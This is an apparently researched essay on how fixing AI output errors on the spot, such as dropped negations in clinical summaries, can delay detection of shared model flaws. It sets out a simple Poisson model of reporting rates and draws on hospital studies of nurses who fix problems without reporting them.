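# Does fixing AI failures on the spot deprive incident reporting of the information it needs?

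## The question: who learns of a failure that has already been fixed?

Incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that people who were not there can learn from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals among the industries with established reporting systems. Such systems were still rare for AI when the paper was written. Voluntary systems depend on people choosing to report, and someone who has just fixed a problem has little reason to report it.

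*Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015) includes an example from a nurse educator at a teaching hospital in Ontario, where the alcohol swabs had dried out. Nurses would open five or six dry swabs, find a wet one and carry on working. Eventually one person asked the educator why all the swabs were dry. Every nurse had fixed the problem for themselves by finding a wet swab, but most of them fixed and forgot, telling nobody who could remove the cause. The one who asked fixed and reported, which gave the hospital something to investigate.

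In a hypothetical AI case, many hospitals and law firms use the same language model to summarise their records, and it occasionally drops a negation. "Do not restart warfarin", an instruction about a blood thinner, becomes "restart warfarin", and "The tenant did not waive the deposit" becomes "the tenant waived the deposit". A doctor or paralegal notices the mistake, corrects it and carries on. Each organisation has seen only one or two of these errors, and the company that trained the model hasn't heard about any of them.

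*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) documents errors of this sort. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences of clinical notes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written from transcripts of consultations, and found 191 that the transcripts did not support. Of those, 56 were negation errors, most of them in the treatment plan section. The researchers thought these the most worrying kind because a later reader without the transcript struggles to tell which version is true. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its error rate is no guide to those of current models. But whichever model makes a negation error, someone who was at the consultation can easily correct it, while a later reader will find it hard to notice.

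Doctors also routinely correct AI errors by hand. For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed British general practitioners through a doctors' website in August 2025. They found 141 who used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Of these, 57% corrected errors often or almost always, and 86% used the same product, Heidi Health. Many were therefore correcting the same product's drafts, each in their own surgery. Blease and colleagues asked about errors, corrections, workload and consent, but not about whether the doctors told the supplier.

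### From developer to user

Several organisations can stand between a model and the doctor who reads its output. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, adapt or use AI. Three roles matter when a model fails. The developer trains the model and can change it. A deployer builds the model into its own product or work. The user reads the output. One chain can contain two deployers, for instance a company that sells a note-writing product built on someone else's model and a hospital that buys the product for its wards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that European law calls the company a "system provider" and only the hospital a "deployer".

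The user has the best view of any single failure. The doctor heard the patient and knows that the answer was no. But the doctor can change only the draft or the wording of the request. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that users often have little view of what happens upstream. Large corporate customers can exert real influence on a model's supplier, according to the same paper, but a single surgery probably cannot.

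A deployer sees more cases and can change more: the standing instructions it gives the model, the checks on the output, the version it uses and the supplier. It can seldom look inside the model. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a study in a single medical group, describes independent safety checks as difficult because the underlying models are proprietary, which leaves only their outputs to judge. A deployer also can't see what happens at other deployers. A hospital that notices three dropped negations in a year cannot tell from those alone whether the cause is a poor microphone, a badly written template or a defective model.

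Only the developer can remove the defect for everybody, but it is badly placed to know that a given output was wrong. It may have the request and the answer, if contracts and privacy rules let it keep them, but the correction happens later, in the hospital's own record system. In the negation case, the developer could in principle still find the missing word by automatically comparing the summary with the transcript, which is sent with the request. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer loses even this check. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers of such models may be ill equipped to track their effects directly.

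Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. This matters more for failures that organisations may not be able to handle as well separately. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that one change to the model addresses certain risks, such as reproducing sensitive training data, more reliably than overlapping safeguards at every firm downstream. Dropped negations look like another example. But the developer can make that change only if it learns of the failure, and Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system.

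### The usual local fixes

In a local fix, the person or organisation that encountered a failure removes its effect where it occurred, without changing the model. Six kinds of local fix are common, and they differ considerably in what evidence of the failure they leave.

| Local fix | In the dropped-negation case | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The user asks for the summary again and gets a correct one | Two similar requests in a log, if anyone keeps the log; no reason given |
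| Manual correction | The doctor types "not" back in | A difference between draft and final text, if the software stores both |
| Prompt change | The deployer adds an instruction to preserve every negation | The old and new instructions, if the deployer keeps versions |
| Filter | The deployer holds back summaries whose negations do not match the source | The rule itself, and often a count of how many times it fired |
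| Rollback | The deployer returns to an earlier version of the model or prompt | A dated entry in its deployment records |
| Change of model | The deployer moves to another developer's model | A new configuration or contract; the old developer sees usage fall but not why |

Retries and manual corrections are the fixes available to ordinary users, and they leave the least trace. Even when software stores the edits, the record can be too coarse to use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe, and the vendor reported what percentage of the text they had edited. That percentage doesn't show whether a doctor shortened sentences for style or reversed the meaning of a prescription. The more serious correction may even produce the lower percentage, since restoring a missing "not"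 changes only one word.

Deployers often try several fixes in turn. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes how a group of hospitals in Taiwan found, during development and early testing, that their model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team first rewrote the prompt to forbid new values, then required a nurse to review and confirm each note. It still judged the risk unacceptable, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the figures directly from the record. This removed the danger in those hospitals, but the model could still invent temperatures elsewhere. Outsiders can learn of the episode because the team wrote it up.

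A prompt change can also work well enough to remove a deployer's motive for telling anyone about the failure. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts on the same 25 consultations. The later prompt added an instruction to include all important negations, among other changes. Major unsupported statements fell from four to one, and major omissions fell from 24 to ten. The numbers are small and several parts of the prompt changed at once, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the negation instruction in particular. A deployer with that result would reasonably keep the new prompt and move on to other work.

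### Anomaly, near miss, incident, shared flaw

An anomaly is any behaviour of an AI system that its user or operator did not expect or want, whether or not it is harmful. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by chance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) gives examples of both from a cardiology clinic working in Dutch. The clinic's AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, an anomaly more likely to confuse a reader than mislead one. Another draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" when the patient had only described a history of cancer. This was a near miss because the cardiologists caught it.

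A shared flaw is a defect in a model that can cause failures at every organisation using it. It is an ongoing condition, whereas anomalies and near misses are events, and one flaw may cause many of them. Wei and Heim make a similar distinction between AI "issues" or "flaws" and AI incidents.

The word "incident" has no agreed meaning. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow, calls actual harms incidents and potential ones hazards in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Its companion article, *Name it to tame it*, defines an incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as one that "could plausibly lead" to any of these. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and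 McGregor (2026), who edit this public archive of reported cases, also count "near harm" as an incident, provided that something outside the system stopped the harm. Under that rule, a case in which a bank employee halts a transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster counts, but one in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

How the dropped negation is classified depends on when someone catches it and whose definitions are used. If "restart warfarin" gets into the signed note and the patient bleeds, the OECD and the database would both call that an incident. If a pharmacist queries the instruction before dispensing the drug, it is a hazard for the OECD and, if someone documents it publicly, probably a near-harm incident for the database. Most often, the doctor corrects the draft before signing. Hewitt and Chreim use the Canadian Patient Safety Institute's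 scheme, which would call this a near miss because the error never reached the patient. (An error that reached the patient without discernible harm would be a "no-harm incident".) The OECD's wording would make it a hazard at most. Atherton and McGregor exclude it by default, along with other model errors that stay inside private drafting and have no consequential use.

The best-known public collection excludes caught drafts, the most common event that local fixes produce. The exclusion is sensible, since an archive of every software defect would be of little use for studying harm. Most caught drafts also fall below legal reporting thresholds, the levels of harm or risk at which a rule requires a report. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. This broad sense suits the problem better, because the narrow one leaves most of the relevant failures without a name.

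Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved whether one model's failures across many separate deployments count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database partly answers this by defining a "variant" as a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. Someone looking for a shared flaw needs the events recorded separately, to know how often the failure occurs, and linked to each other.

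### Three questions in one

The choice is usually whether to report a failure as well as fix it. Nobody proposes that a doctor leave "restart warfarin" in a note so that the developer gets better data. Hewitt and Chreim describe a practitioner who is about to give a drug and notices that the dose is far too high. In both of the courses they describe, the practitioner checks the order and gives the right dose, but in one the practitioner also fills out a report. Reporting adds some work to the fix. For AI, that work includes keeping a copy of the faulty output, because a correction that overwrites the draft destroys the evidence.

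Hewitt and Chreim found that most staff in one hospital department fixed problems without reporting them. This could be less of a problem with AI, because software can keep traces of a failure that a dry swab cannot. It could also be worse, because retyping a word takes even less thought than opening another swab packet.

A shared flaw may still come to light when most people who fix the failure don't report it. The developer may find the dropped negation in its own tests or hear about it from one persistent customer. Silence does more damage when the failure is too rare at each organisation to look like a pattern. Then only pooling records from many organisations can produce enough similar reports to show that separate failures come from one flaw. Bommasani and colleagues expect pooled reports from developers and users to expose weaknesses common to several systems, though for AI this is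 still largely an argument by analogy with other industries.

More reporting may not help. One nurse told Hewitt and Chreim that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every wrong bag of fluid that somebody picked up and put back. Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-inclusive criteria can also overwhelm the people who receive reports, making the important ones hard to find. Where reports go matters as much as how many there are. A thousand reports of missing words would not change the model if they went no further than each hospital's own risk office.

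## A simple model of how unreported fixes delay detection

A small mathematical model can show how much delay and harm follow when people fix failures without reporting them. Drug-safety researchers have long used such models because their field also relies on people choosing to report. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) found that voluntary reports generally had a low chance of revealing a new side effect. They calculated this chance from the reporting rate, the number of patients, how common the complaint was without the drug, and how strongly the drug was linked to it.

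### From failures to reports

Suppose that 200 deployers each run 1,000 tasks a month on the model that drops negations, and that the flaw appears once in 20,000 tasks. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Together the deployers run 200,000 tasks a month, so they encounter ten failures.

Testing can easily miss a flaw this rare. A developer that tries 5,000 such tasks before release has only a 22% chance of seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that standard evaluations can miss risks that emerge only at the scale of deployment. It offers a way to forecast some of these risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as the developer tested.

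The model treats failures as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random, independently of one another, and at a steady average rate. If the average number in some period is *a*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−a) and the chance of seeing exactly one is a × e^(−a). A single deployer averages 0.6 failures a year, so it has a 55% chance of seeing none, a 33% chance of seeing one and a 12% chance of seeing two or more. About 176 of the 200 deployers would therefore see at most one failure in the year and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

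Now suppose every failure has the same chance, *q*, of leading to a report. The reports then also form a Poisson process, with a rate of 10*q* a month instead of ten. Mathematicians call this thinning. The average wait for the first report is 1/(10*q*) months, and the average wait for the fifth is five times as long. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) applies the same reasoning to incidents that residents report, where the average delay is one divided by the reporting rate.

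The chance of a report depends on whether somebody fixed the failure. Let *f* be the share of failures that people fix, *u* the share of unfixed failures that they report and *v* the share of fixes that they report. Then

q = (1 − f)u + fv

The example also assumes that each unfixed failure causes one harm and each fixed failure causes none. Five reports are enough to reveal the shared flaw, and the developer removes it as soon as the fifth arrives. People report half of the unfixed failures and, in one version of the example, 7% of the fixed ones, a figure taken from field studies of hospital staff.

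| Failures fixed | Fixes reported | Reports a month | Average months to detection | Average harms before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | None | 0.25 | 20 | 10 |
| 95% | 7% | 0.92 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 95% | All | 9.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When people fix 95% of failures and report 7% of the fixes, the flaw lasts more than five times as long as it would with no fixing, but does about a quarter of the harm. Reporting every fix would cut the remaining harm by another factor of ten, though someone would have to read ten reports a month. These figures are averages, and the timing varies considerably by chance. With 7% of fixes reported, the fifth report arrives within 2.7 months in 10% of cases and takes more than 8.7 months in another 10%.

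### The formula for harm before detection

Let *k* be the number of reports that reveal the flaw. If a share q of failures leads to reports, k reports take k/q failures on average. A share 1 − f of those failures does harm. The expected harm before detection, *H*, is therefore

H = k(1 − f) / [(1 − f)u + fv]

Dividing top and bottom by 1 − f gives a form that is easier to read:

H = k / [u + v × f/(1 − f)]

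The fraction f/(1 − f) is the number of fixed failures for each unfixed one, which is 19 when people fix 95%. The third row of the table is then 5/(0.5 + 0.07 × 19), or 2.7. The failure rate cancels out, so a more common flaw does the same expected harm before its fifth report, although that report comes sooner.

If people never report their fixes, v is zero and H is k/u. Only unfixed failures then produce reports. In the example, people report half of those, so it takes ten harms to produce five reports, however good people are at fixing. Fixing 95% of failures spreads the ten harms over 20 months, and fixing 99% spreads them over 100.

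Under these assumptions, local fixes never increase the expected harm before detection. They delay the harm if nobody reports them and reduce it if anybody does, which is a milder effect than the term "masking" suggests. Delaying harm also helps, because the developer may find the flaw by other means. If the developer has a 5% chance of doing so each month, expected harm falls to about 6 when people fix 95% of failures and report none of the fixes, compared with 9.7 when they fix no failures. Fixes also protect people while the developer repairs the flaw. A one-month repair adds ten harms if nobody fixes failures and half a harm if people fix 95% of them.

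The sums are much more sensitive to u and k. Half is a defensible value for u in one setting, hospitals. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported that hospitals' own systems had missed half of the known cases it traced of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff often had not considered the event to be harm.

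Reporting rates are far lower in other counts. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a search for warning signs in past cases detected adverse drug events at 37 times the hospital's voluntary reporting rate. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) gives the example of Pandemrix, a flu vaccine later found to carry a risk of narcolepsy. By mid-August 2010, the Finnish authorities had one report of narcolepsy in the affected age group, while an epidemiological study counted 46 cases. If people report one in 40 unfixed failures and none of the failures they fix, it takes 200 harms instead of ten to produce five reports.

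Five reports may also be too few. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination to see when statistical tests would have flagged a group whose share of the reports exceeded its share of vaccinations. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and the size of the excess required. Spotting a strange software error is a different task and may need fewer reports. But H rises in proportion to k, so needing 34 reports instead of five would raise the number of harms from ten to 68.

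### Where the assumptions fail

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, doubling roughly every nine months. If nobody reports fixes, growth at that rate would bring the expected number of reports to five after about 12 months, instead of 20 months with steady use. It would not change the expected number of harms before detection, which depends on how many failures occur, not how quickly. It does raise the harm during repair, because more people are using the flawed model by the time anyone notices.

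A more serious problem for the model is that later failures may be more severe. According to *PosteriorBench* (2026), rare unwanted behaviours have increasingly serious consequences as language models spread into higher-stakes settings. Suppose average severity doubles every year. With no fixing, the flaw does damage equivalent to about ten harms at the initial severity, because it is detected in only a month. With 95% of failures fixed and no fixes reported, the damage is equivalent to about 24 such harms, because the harms that still occur are spread over a longer period and become more severe. If people report even 7% of their fixes, the damage is equivalent to only 3.3.

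The share of failures that people can fix may also shrink as automation increases. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure turns into harm, times the severity of the harm. A local fix lowers the chance that a failure turns into harm but doesn't change the chance of a failure. More automation raises the chance that a failure turns into harm, because fewer people are in a position to catch it first. Their example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that deployed faulty software in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, before anyone could stop it.

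If half of deployers fix 99% of failures and the other half fix 91%, but all report at the same rates, the totals are the same as if everyone fixed 95%. The totals change when the deployers that fix least also report least. If the weaker half reports only 10% of its unfixed failures, expected harm rises from 2.7 to 3.4, and nine-tenths of the total falls on that half.

Habituation can do more damage. People who correct the same mistake every week may stop thinking of it as a failure, and may then not report the occasional one that gets through. If the share of unfixed failures that people report falls from 50% to 10% and nobody reports fixes, expected harm rises from ten to 50. If people also report 7% of fixes, expected harm is only 3.5, but if habituation cuts that rate to 1%, expected harm is 17, more than with no fixing at all.

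There is little direct evidence that people get used to AI failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that as AI becomes routine, individual incidents may get less press coverage, so the AI Incident Database would miss more of them. This is about the behavior of journalists more than users. In drug safety, reports often rise just after a medicine's launch and then decline, a pattern that *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the Weber effect.

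Workarounds can also weaken the motive to remove a cause, which the model leaves out. Morrison (2009), in *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, studied an American engine plant where production workers kept proposing improvements that engineers and maintenance staff had no time to carry out. The backlog could have pushed managers to assign more people, but it also pushed the engineers and maintenance staff to take shortcuts, such as working without the production workers, and each shortcut relieved some of the pressure on managers. In the formula, k is fixed, but a developer whose customers are coping may want more than five reports before it acts.

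### When reports do not look alike

The conclusion about local fixes depends most on the assumption that somebody recognises that the five reports describe the same problem. One user may complain of a missing "not", another of a wrong dose and a third of a summary that "made things up". If a developer counts each of these three descriptions separately and waits for five reports of one kind, it may need as many as 13 reports in total.

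Even careful readers disagree about which incidents belong together. Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge which entries in an incident database matched a precise question. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reports of a flaw also arrive among complaints about other things. Suppose the developer already receives 25 similar-looking complaints a month and notices the flaw only when the extra reports exceed twice the usual random variation in the total. For a Poisson process, that variation is the square root of the expected count. After *t* months, a flaw that produces *r* reports a month has added *rt* reports. The threshold is 2√(25*t*), so detection takes about 100/*r*² months. Halving the rate of reports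 now quadruples the wait. Dai and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for one of their tests, in which the number of reports needed grows with the inverse square of the excess.

This reverses the earlier result. With no fixing, detection takes four months, and 40 harms occur before it. With 95% of failures fixed and 7% of fixes reported, detection takes about ten years and 60 harms occur first, so fixing increases the total. With the same share of failures fixed and every fix reported, detection takes one month and half a harm occurs first. Local fixing starts to reduce the total when about 9% of fixes are reported, whatever the number of background complaints.

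However, few models stay in use for ten years. If the developer retires this one after two years, the flaw will have caused only 12 harms, well below 40. The reversal therefore matters mainly for flaws that pass from one version of a model to the next.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice described this kind of problem. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a software error began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Users complained that month, but the company found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. Two more errors followed in late August, with different symptoms on different platforms, and the combined reports "didn't point to any single cause". The faults were in the software that runs the models, not in the models themselves, but the problem of recognising a pattern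 is the same.

The second case, in spring 2026, involved three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* credits the eventual diagnosis to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. One report that lets an engineer reproduce a failure may help as much as dozens of vague ones. In the formula, such reports lower k, which reduces harm just as more reporting does.

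In the 2025 case, failures also came in clusters, contrary to the Poisson assumption. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got many bad answers and others got none. Drug-safety reports cluster too. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* uses a distribution that allows for extra variation, because monthly counts in such databases tend to vary more than a Poisson process would. Clustering makes the time to detection less predictable. It can also mislead, because five reports from one hospital look like a problem specific to that hospital.

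### Flaws that are missing because they are easy to fix

Suppose that the same model has another flaw, which also causes ten failures a month, but nobody catches these failures in time. If people report half of them, the developer receives 60 reports a year. If people fix 95% of dropped negations, and report 7% of the fixes and half of the rest, the developer receives only about 11 reports of those. Someone counting reports would conclude that the uncaught failure is more than five times as common, although both occur equally often.

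Failures that are easier to fix enter the record less often, which is a selection bias. Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for medicines in *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*. Comparing two drugs by their reports becomes even less reliable if doctors under-report one more than the other.

Despite the bias, developers can still use the record to rank failures by the harm they currently cause. The uncaught failure causes 120 harms a year and the dropped negation six, so a developer is right to prioritize the first. If people reported no fixes at all, the counts would be 60 and three, exactly in proportion to the harm. But the record is a poor guide to how often the model fails, and so to what would happen if people stopped fixing its failures. A group of deployers that saw three reports of the dropped negation in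 a year might reasonably decide to stop checking the drafts, and the failure would then cause 120 harms a year instead of six.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's own software. In December 2024 its engineers found that the system occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error that it had hidden for eight months and that sometimes produced completely wrong results. Anthropic's engineers knew about this workaround because they had built it, but a developer usually doesn't know about the ones its customers build.

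Correcting for the bias requires information from outside the reports. Dai and colleagues do this by assuming a limit on the bias. If a group of people makes up at least 1.75 times its expected share of the reports, and reports its harms at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. In the example above, people report the uncaught failure about 5.5 times as readily as the dropped negation, so a limit of 1.25 would be far too low. Caster and colleagues derive an upper limit on a drug's risk from reports alone, but only if people report the side effect at least as readily as other side effects. That is plausible for a serious illness, but people probably report an error less readily than others if it takes two seconds to correct.

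Public databases add further filters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident enters a database only if it is detected, recognised as an AI failure, recorded, disclosed, picked up by the database and judged within scope. The biases at these six stages multiply, so if half of the remaining cases passed each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the end. Those that do tend to be striking, unlike an error that someone corrects in a draft. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on the social network X about AI systems that appeared to pursue hidden aims, acknowledges a bias towards behaviour dramatic enough to make somebody post.

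### What a model can and cannot establish

As a matter of logic, the model shows that local fixes need not increase harm by hiding a flaw. But they can do so when later harms are more severe, when people get used to failures, or when reports have to stand out from other complaints. In each case, reporting enough of the fixes makes fixing advantageous again.

The model cannot show whether those conditions hold for any real AI system. A count of reports cannot supply the missing values either, because five reports a month could mean that people report half of ten failures or 1% of 500.

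Srivastava and Sah calculate that Knight Capital's deployment had a 98% chance of failing by dividing the firm's actual loss by an assumed maximum loss and an assumed chance of harm. This is too little evidence to fill in the formula, because a single loss cannot show how likely it was, and different assumptions would have given a different percentage.

The value most worth measuring is v, the share of fixes that people report, because the formula multiplies it by 19 when people fix 95% of failures. Raising v from 7% to 20% would cut expected harm in the basic example from 2.7 to 1.2. Because v can't be calculated from the reports alone, measuring it requires watching people at work or comparing their drafts with the final versions.

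## Field studies in hospitals: what staff do after they fix a problem

The 7% in the worked example, the share of fixes that people report, comes from *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003). The study draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on interviews with twelve nurses. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. The ninth, a small community hospital near their offices, accounted for 34% of the hours, though they judged its nurses typical of those at the other eight. This sample can't provide a national average, and if it is biased, it probably leans towards hospitals that handle failures well.

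### What the observers counted

The nurses encountered 194 failures, or six to seven in an eight-hour shift. Tucker and Edmondson divide failures into errors and problems. An error is an unnecessary or wrongly performed task that better use of existing information would have prevented. For example, one patient went through the preparation for a colonoscopy before a specialist reviewed her case and cancelled the procedure. A problem is an interruption in which the nurse can't carry out a task because something is missing or in the way. Of the failures, 166 (86%) were problems and 28 were errors. The proportion partly reflects the nurses' point of view, since people notice a missing syringe at once but not their own errors while making them.

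One night a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, in which the worker gets what the task needs but doesn't address the cause of the problem. In second-order problem solving, the worker also does something about the cause. In their example, a new intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him on his specialised bed, despite a colleague's protests. When intensive care rang to ask for the bed, the colleague returned it and also phoned the unit's manager to explain what had happened, so that the manager could tell the new nurse.

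For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what it took to carry on. Tucker and Edmondson defined the other 7% broadly, counting any response that drew attention to the problem, even a passing word to the right person. When nurses needed help, they tended to ask somebody they knew well instead of whoever could correct the cause.

That 7% comes from only twelve cases. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 4% to 12%, and the uncertainty is wider than that because the cases come from so few nurses. In the basic example, where people fix 95% of failures, expected harm before detection would be about 4 at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher one, compared with the original 2.7.

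It is also unclear how far the figure applies to dangerous failures. Missing linen wasn't about to harm anyone, and a nurse who doesn't mention it might well report an overdose that she caught in time, which suggests that 7% is too low for near misses. On the other hand, Tucker and Edmondson counted telling a manager or another department, which is much less than a report that reaches people outside the hospital. This suggests that 7% is too high for reports to an outside supplier.

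Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have removed. Tucker and Edmondson put the cost at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital, assuming a salary of $40,000 and a loss of 8% of each shift. Thirty-three minutes is closer to 7%, which would give about $220,000. Each fix seemed minor to the nurse who made it, but together the fixes were expensive for the hospital, and the expense never appeared as a single item that a manager could question.

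### How fixing can crowd out reporting

Tucker and Edmondson reject two explanations for why nurses didn't report the problems they fixed: that the problems were difficult, and that the nurses were lazy. Typical problems were simple, such as a missing medicine or an ordinary meal delivered to a diabetic patient. Nine in ten of the nurses observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average.

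Their explanation is a feedback model, a diagram of causes that act on one another. Its central loop keeps the ward running. When an obstacle appears, the nurse works around it. The obstacle disappears and the nurse returns to the patient, but the cause remains, so the obstacle comes back.

Each fix also makes second-order work a little less likely. It takes time that the nurse could have spent tracing the cause. Seven of nine interviewed nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle, and someone who enjoys coping alone has less reason to involve others. Over months, small obstacles also burn nurses out, making them less likely to pursue the supply department about linen.

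The model traces the habit of first-order fixing to features of hospital work that managers usually encourage:

- Vigilance: the profession teaches nurses to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. This makes them quick to act, but also inclined to act alone.
- Efficiency: hospitals staff their wards so tightly that nurses have no spare time to look into causes.
- Empowerment: wards run themselves without a manager close by, so nurses have nobody at hand with authority over other departments. Yet 91% of the problems involved a breakdown in passing information or materials to the nurse.

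Managers can encourage staff to report the problems they fix by being present, making it safe to speak and acting on what they hear. If managers don't act, staff give up. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but nobody listened and "now no one bothers trying". Seven in ten of the interviewed nurses thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Tucker and Edmondson would prefer managers to value the "noisy complainer", who fetches the missing linen and also tells the manager and the supply department about the shortage.

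The arrows in this diagram are hypotheses that Tucker and Edmondson drew from observation and a dozen interviews. They didn't measure whether nurses who fix more problems go on to report less. They illustrate burnout with one nurse who said she would quit tomorrow if she could find decent work with health insurance. Her comment shows that she was unhappy, but not that fixing problems made her unhappy. If the model is right, though, the share of fixes that people report falls as fixing becomes more frequent, rather than staying constant as in the formula. The earlier example of habituation showed how damaging that could be.

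### Harmless, a one-off, or routine

Observers can count what nurses do but have to guess at the reasons. Hewitt and Chreim asked about the reasons in interviews with 40 people in the general medicine department of the Ontario hospital with the dry swabs, including 15 nurses, eight physicians and three pharmacy staff. Employees there could open the reporting system on any networked device, so access was not the obstacle. The interviewees gave three main reasons for fixing a problem without reporting it.

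The most straightforward reason for not reporting was that nobody had come to harm. When a physician wrote an order in the wrong patient's chart, nurses phoned to ask for it in the right one. An educator said they would report this only if something had happened as a result. Some staff applied the same reasoning after a mistake had reached the patient. A resident described a case in which somebody had injected short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The team noticed early, checked the patient's blood sugar and found it normal, and the resident saw no need for a report.

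Another reason for not reporting was that the problem seemed to be a one-off. A nurse who couldn't read a prescription called the doctor, got the dose and gave the drug. She summed up the usual thinking as "If we can fix it, don't report it". She was responsible for her own patient, and a report wouldn't have helped that patient.

Staff also did not report problems that happened constantly. Requests for scans went missing so often that one resident joked they all ended up in a black box. Staff carried requests to radiology by hand to get around this. Nobody reported the lost requests, even though they delayed treatment.

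Together these reasons let staff leave almost any failure unreported, since rare failures look unique and common ones look normal. Believing that a failure is a one-off is an especially weak reason not to report it, because a nurse on one ward is poorly placed to judge whether it is one, as is a doctor who retypes a missing "not".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how a group comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal, even while signs of danger continue or get worse. Hewitt and Chreim apply it to staff who have adapted to a fault for so long that they no longer think of it as one. By then, staff aren't really deciding whether to report it.

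Pannick, Archer and colleagues (2017), in *Translating concerns into action*, found the same thing at a London hospital, where they ran two focus groups with 15 staff and kept field notes for 18 months. Staff found the online reporting system awkward for everyday problems and seldom kept reporting those that recurred. In time they stopped seeing common problems as abnormal. The hospital's clinical risk manager said people had become so used to some things that they didn't report them.

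Reporting a problem did not always lead to change either. For *Learning from near misses*, Jeffs, Berta and colleagues (2012) interviewed 16 clinicians and eight administrators at a large Canadian teaching hospital. Clinicians most often responded to a near miss with a "quick fix", in which they corrected the error and took no further action. They said this was partly because harmless near misses were common and partly because they were afraid to report. Sometimes they did report and heard nothing back, which some called "going into a black hole". The hospital itself made changes only when managers saw both a serious potential for harm and a way to prevent it.

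These interviews give no rates. Jeffs and colleagues call the quick fix the most common response, but they are summarising what people told them, not counting events. Hewitt and Chreim chose 26 of their 40 interviewees with the help of two senior staff, looking for varied views, so the number of people who gave each reason would be a poor guide to how common it was among staff. What people say may also differ from what they do. Hewitt and Chreim count one nurse among the few who fixed and reported, but when they asked whether she would report a prescription for a hundred times the right dose, she said, "I should, yeah".

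### How much harm hospitals record

Nobody has a register of caught errors to compare with incident reports, but investigators can find out how often hospitals record events that did hurt a patient. That rate helps in estimating u, the share of unfixed failures that people report. The worked example set u at one half, based on the 2025 HHS OIG report, but the details of that report suggest that this value is too high.

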